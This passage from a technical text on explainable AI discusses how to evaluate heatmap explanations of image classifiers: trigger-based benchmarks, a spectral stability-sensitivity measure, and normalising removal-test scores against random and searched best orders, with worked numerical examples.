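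This is the most encouraging result for removal tests, but it doesn't validate the usual versions. Yang and colleagues did not run the test with black pixels or noise on the same heatmaps, so their results don't show how much an ordinary replacement distorts the ranking. They also left out LRP, occlusion, LIME and SHAP, so the benchmark can't confirm LRP's success on the synthetic scenes or show whether occlusion has an unfair advantage.

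The trigger is also an imperfect known answer, because a network may need only part of it. If the trigger has 100 pixels and the network responds to only 20, an explanation that marks exactly those 20 has a recall of 0.20, even though restoring them removes the trigger's effect completely. The removal score is the correct one in this case, because the known answer includes 80 pixels that the network doesn't use. Yang and colleagues found that making the trigger more visible did not improve recall. A more visible trigger may let the network rely on a smaller part of it, which would explain the result, but they did not test this.

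Restoring half a trigger can also create an unfamiliar image. Yang and colleagues argue that such images stay close to the training data because each lies between a clean image and a triggered one. This limits how much the pixels can change, but the network never trained on half-triggers, so its output for them may still be unreliable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't completely eliminate the problem.

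In both benchmarks, the evidence is concentrated in a known object or pattern, so they provide little guidance on photographs where the evidence is spread across most of the image, such as the cluttered scenes in the 2015 comparison.

### What one removal score leaves out

A removal test usually examines the heatmap for one class, so it can't show whether the method would produce nearly the same heatmap for every other class. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* measures this by computing a heatmap for every class on the same image, dividing each heatmap by its sum, and using the results as the columns of a matrix. The singular values, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, describe how strongly the matrix can amplify different combinations of class scores.

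A large $\sigma_1$ means that a small change in the class scores can greatly change the explanation, so the paper uses $1/\sigma_1$ as a measure of stability. If all the other singular values are zero, every class has the same heatmap up to a scaling factor. The paper therefore measures sensitivity to the class by the combined size of all the singular values, and multiplies the two measures:

$$\mathrm{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1} \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

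The table shows how this works with two features and two classes.

| Heatmap for class A | Heatmap for class B | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.05 |

The identical heatmaps in the second row score low because they don't distinguish the classes. The heatmaps in the third row distinguish the classes but are unstable because large positive and negative scores cancel.

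The paper varied a setting of LRP called $\gamma$, which gives more weight to positive contributions. Raising it makes heatmaps smoother but less specific to the class. On 100 ImageNet photographs, SSM scores were best at $\gamma = 0.04$, while pixel-flipping scores over the first 5% of pixels were best at 0.3. The paper describes heatmaps at 0.3 as stable but insensitive, so the setting with the best pixel-flipping score may produce heatmaps that differ little between classes. On MNIST, the best values of $\gamma$ for the two measures were closer, at 0.04 and 0.07.

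SSM can't replace the removal test, because it doesn't measure whether the marked features affect the output. An explanation that assigned a different arbitrary pixel to each class would get the highest possible SSM. A tester can instead add a class check to the removal test by removing features according to the runner-up class's heatmap while still tracking the output for the predicted class. If that output falls as much as it does with the predicted class's own heatmap, the method may not be distinguishing the classes. The two classes may also share their evidence, as two breeds of dog would, so it is better to repeat the check with a class that has little in common with the predicted one.

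### Random and brute-force reference orders

Arras and colleagues recommend comparing every removal curve with the curves for two reference orders, a random one and the best possible one. The best order is found by brute-force search, using the same image, classifier and replacement for the removed inputs. The difference between the two reference curves shows how much better than random an explanation can score on the test.

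Suppose an explanation has a most-relevant-first area of 0.25 on each of two images, and a random order averages 0.30 on both. On the first image, the search finds an order with an area of 0.05, so the explanation's improvement over random is 0.05 out of a possible 0.25, or 20%. On the second image, the best order found has an area of 0.24, so the same improvement is 83% of what was possible. The raw scores are identical, but the explanation is close to the limit only on the second image.

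Written as a formula, the share is

$$\frac{A_{\text{random}} - A}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{best}}}$$

where $A$ is the explanation's area. It is 0 for an average random order, 1 for the best order and negative for a ranking that does worse than chance. The normalised AOPC from the comparison of language models uses the worst order as its zero point instead, so a random ranking can have a fairly high score there. When the best order barely beats a random one, the denominator is close to zero and the share is unstable. The tester should report such images separately.

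A full search is rarely possible, since even 49 patches have about 563 trillion possible sets. A greedy search is much faster, taking 1,225 passes for 49 patches. At each step, it tries removing each remaining patch, then removes the one that lowers the output most.

Redundant evidence can mislead a greedy search. Consider

$$f(x) = 0.8\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

with all inputs at 1. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes nothing, so the greedy search removes $x_3$ first.

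| Order | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.65 |
| Best: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1, 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.55 |
| Random (average over all orders) | 1, 0.93, 0.6, 0 | 0.63 |

The greedy order is worse than a random one here, so it can't serve as the upper limit. Edin and colleagues' beam search finds the best order here if it keeps two orders at each step. If an explanation still scores better than the beam search's order on a real image, the tester should use that explanation's score as the limit instead.

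The best order shows which removals lower this output fastest, and Arras and colleagues say it can itself be seen as a valid explanation. But a search that optimises the score can exploit the classifier's errors on unfamiliar images, as EQO did with the shape of its masks, so a good explanation may fall short of the limit. Repeating the comparison with another replacement helps to detect this. If the order found with black patches loses most of its lead when the tester uses inpainting, much of that lead probably came from the black patches.
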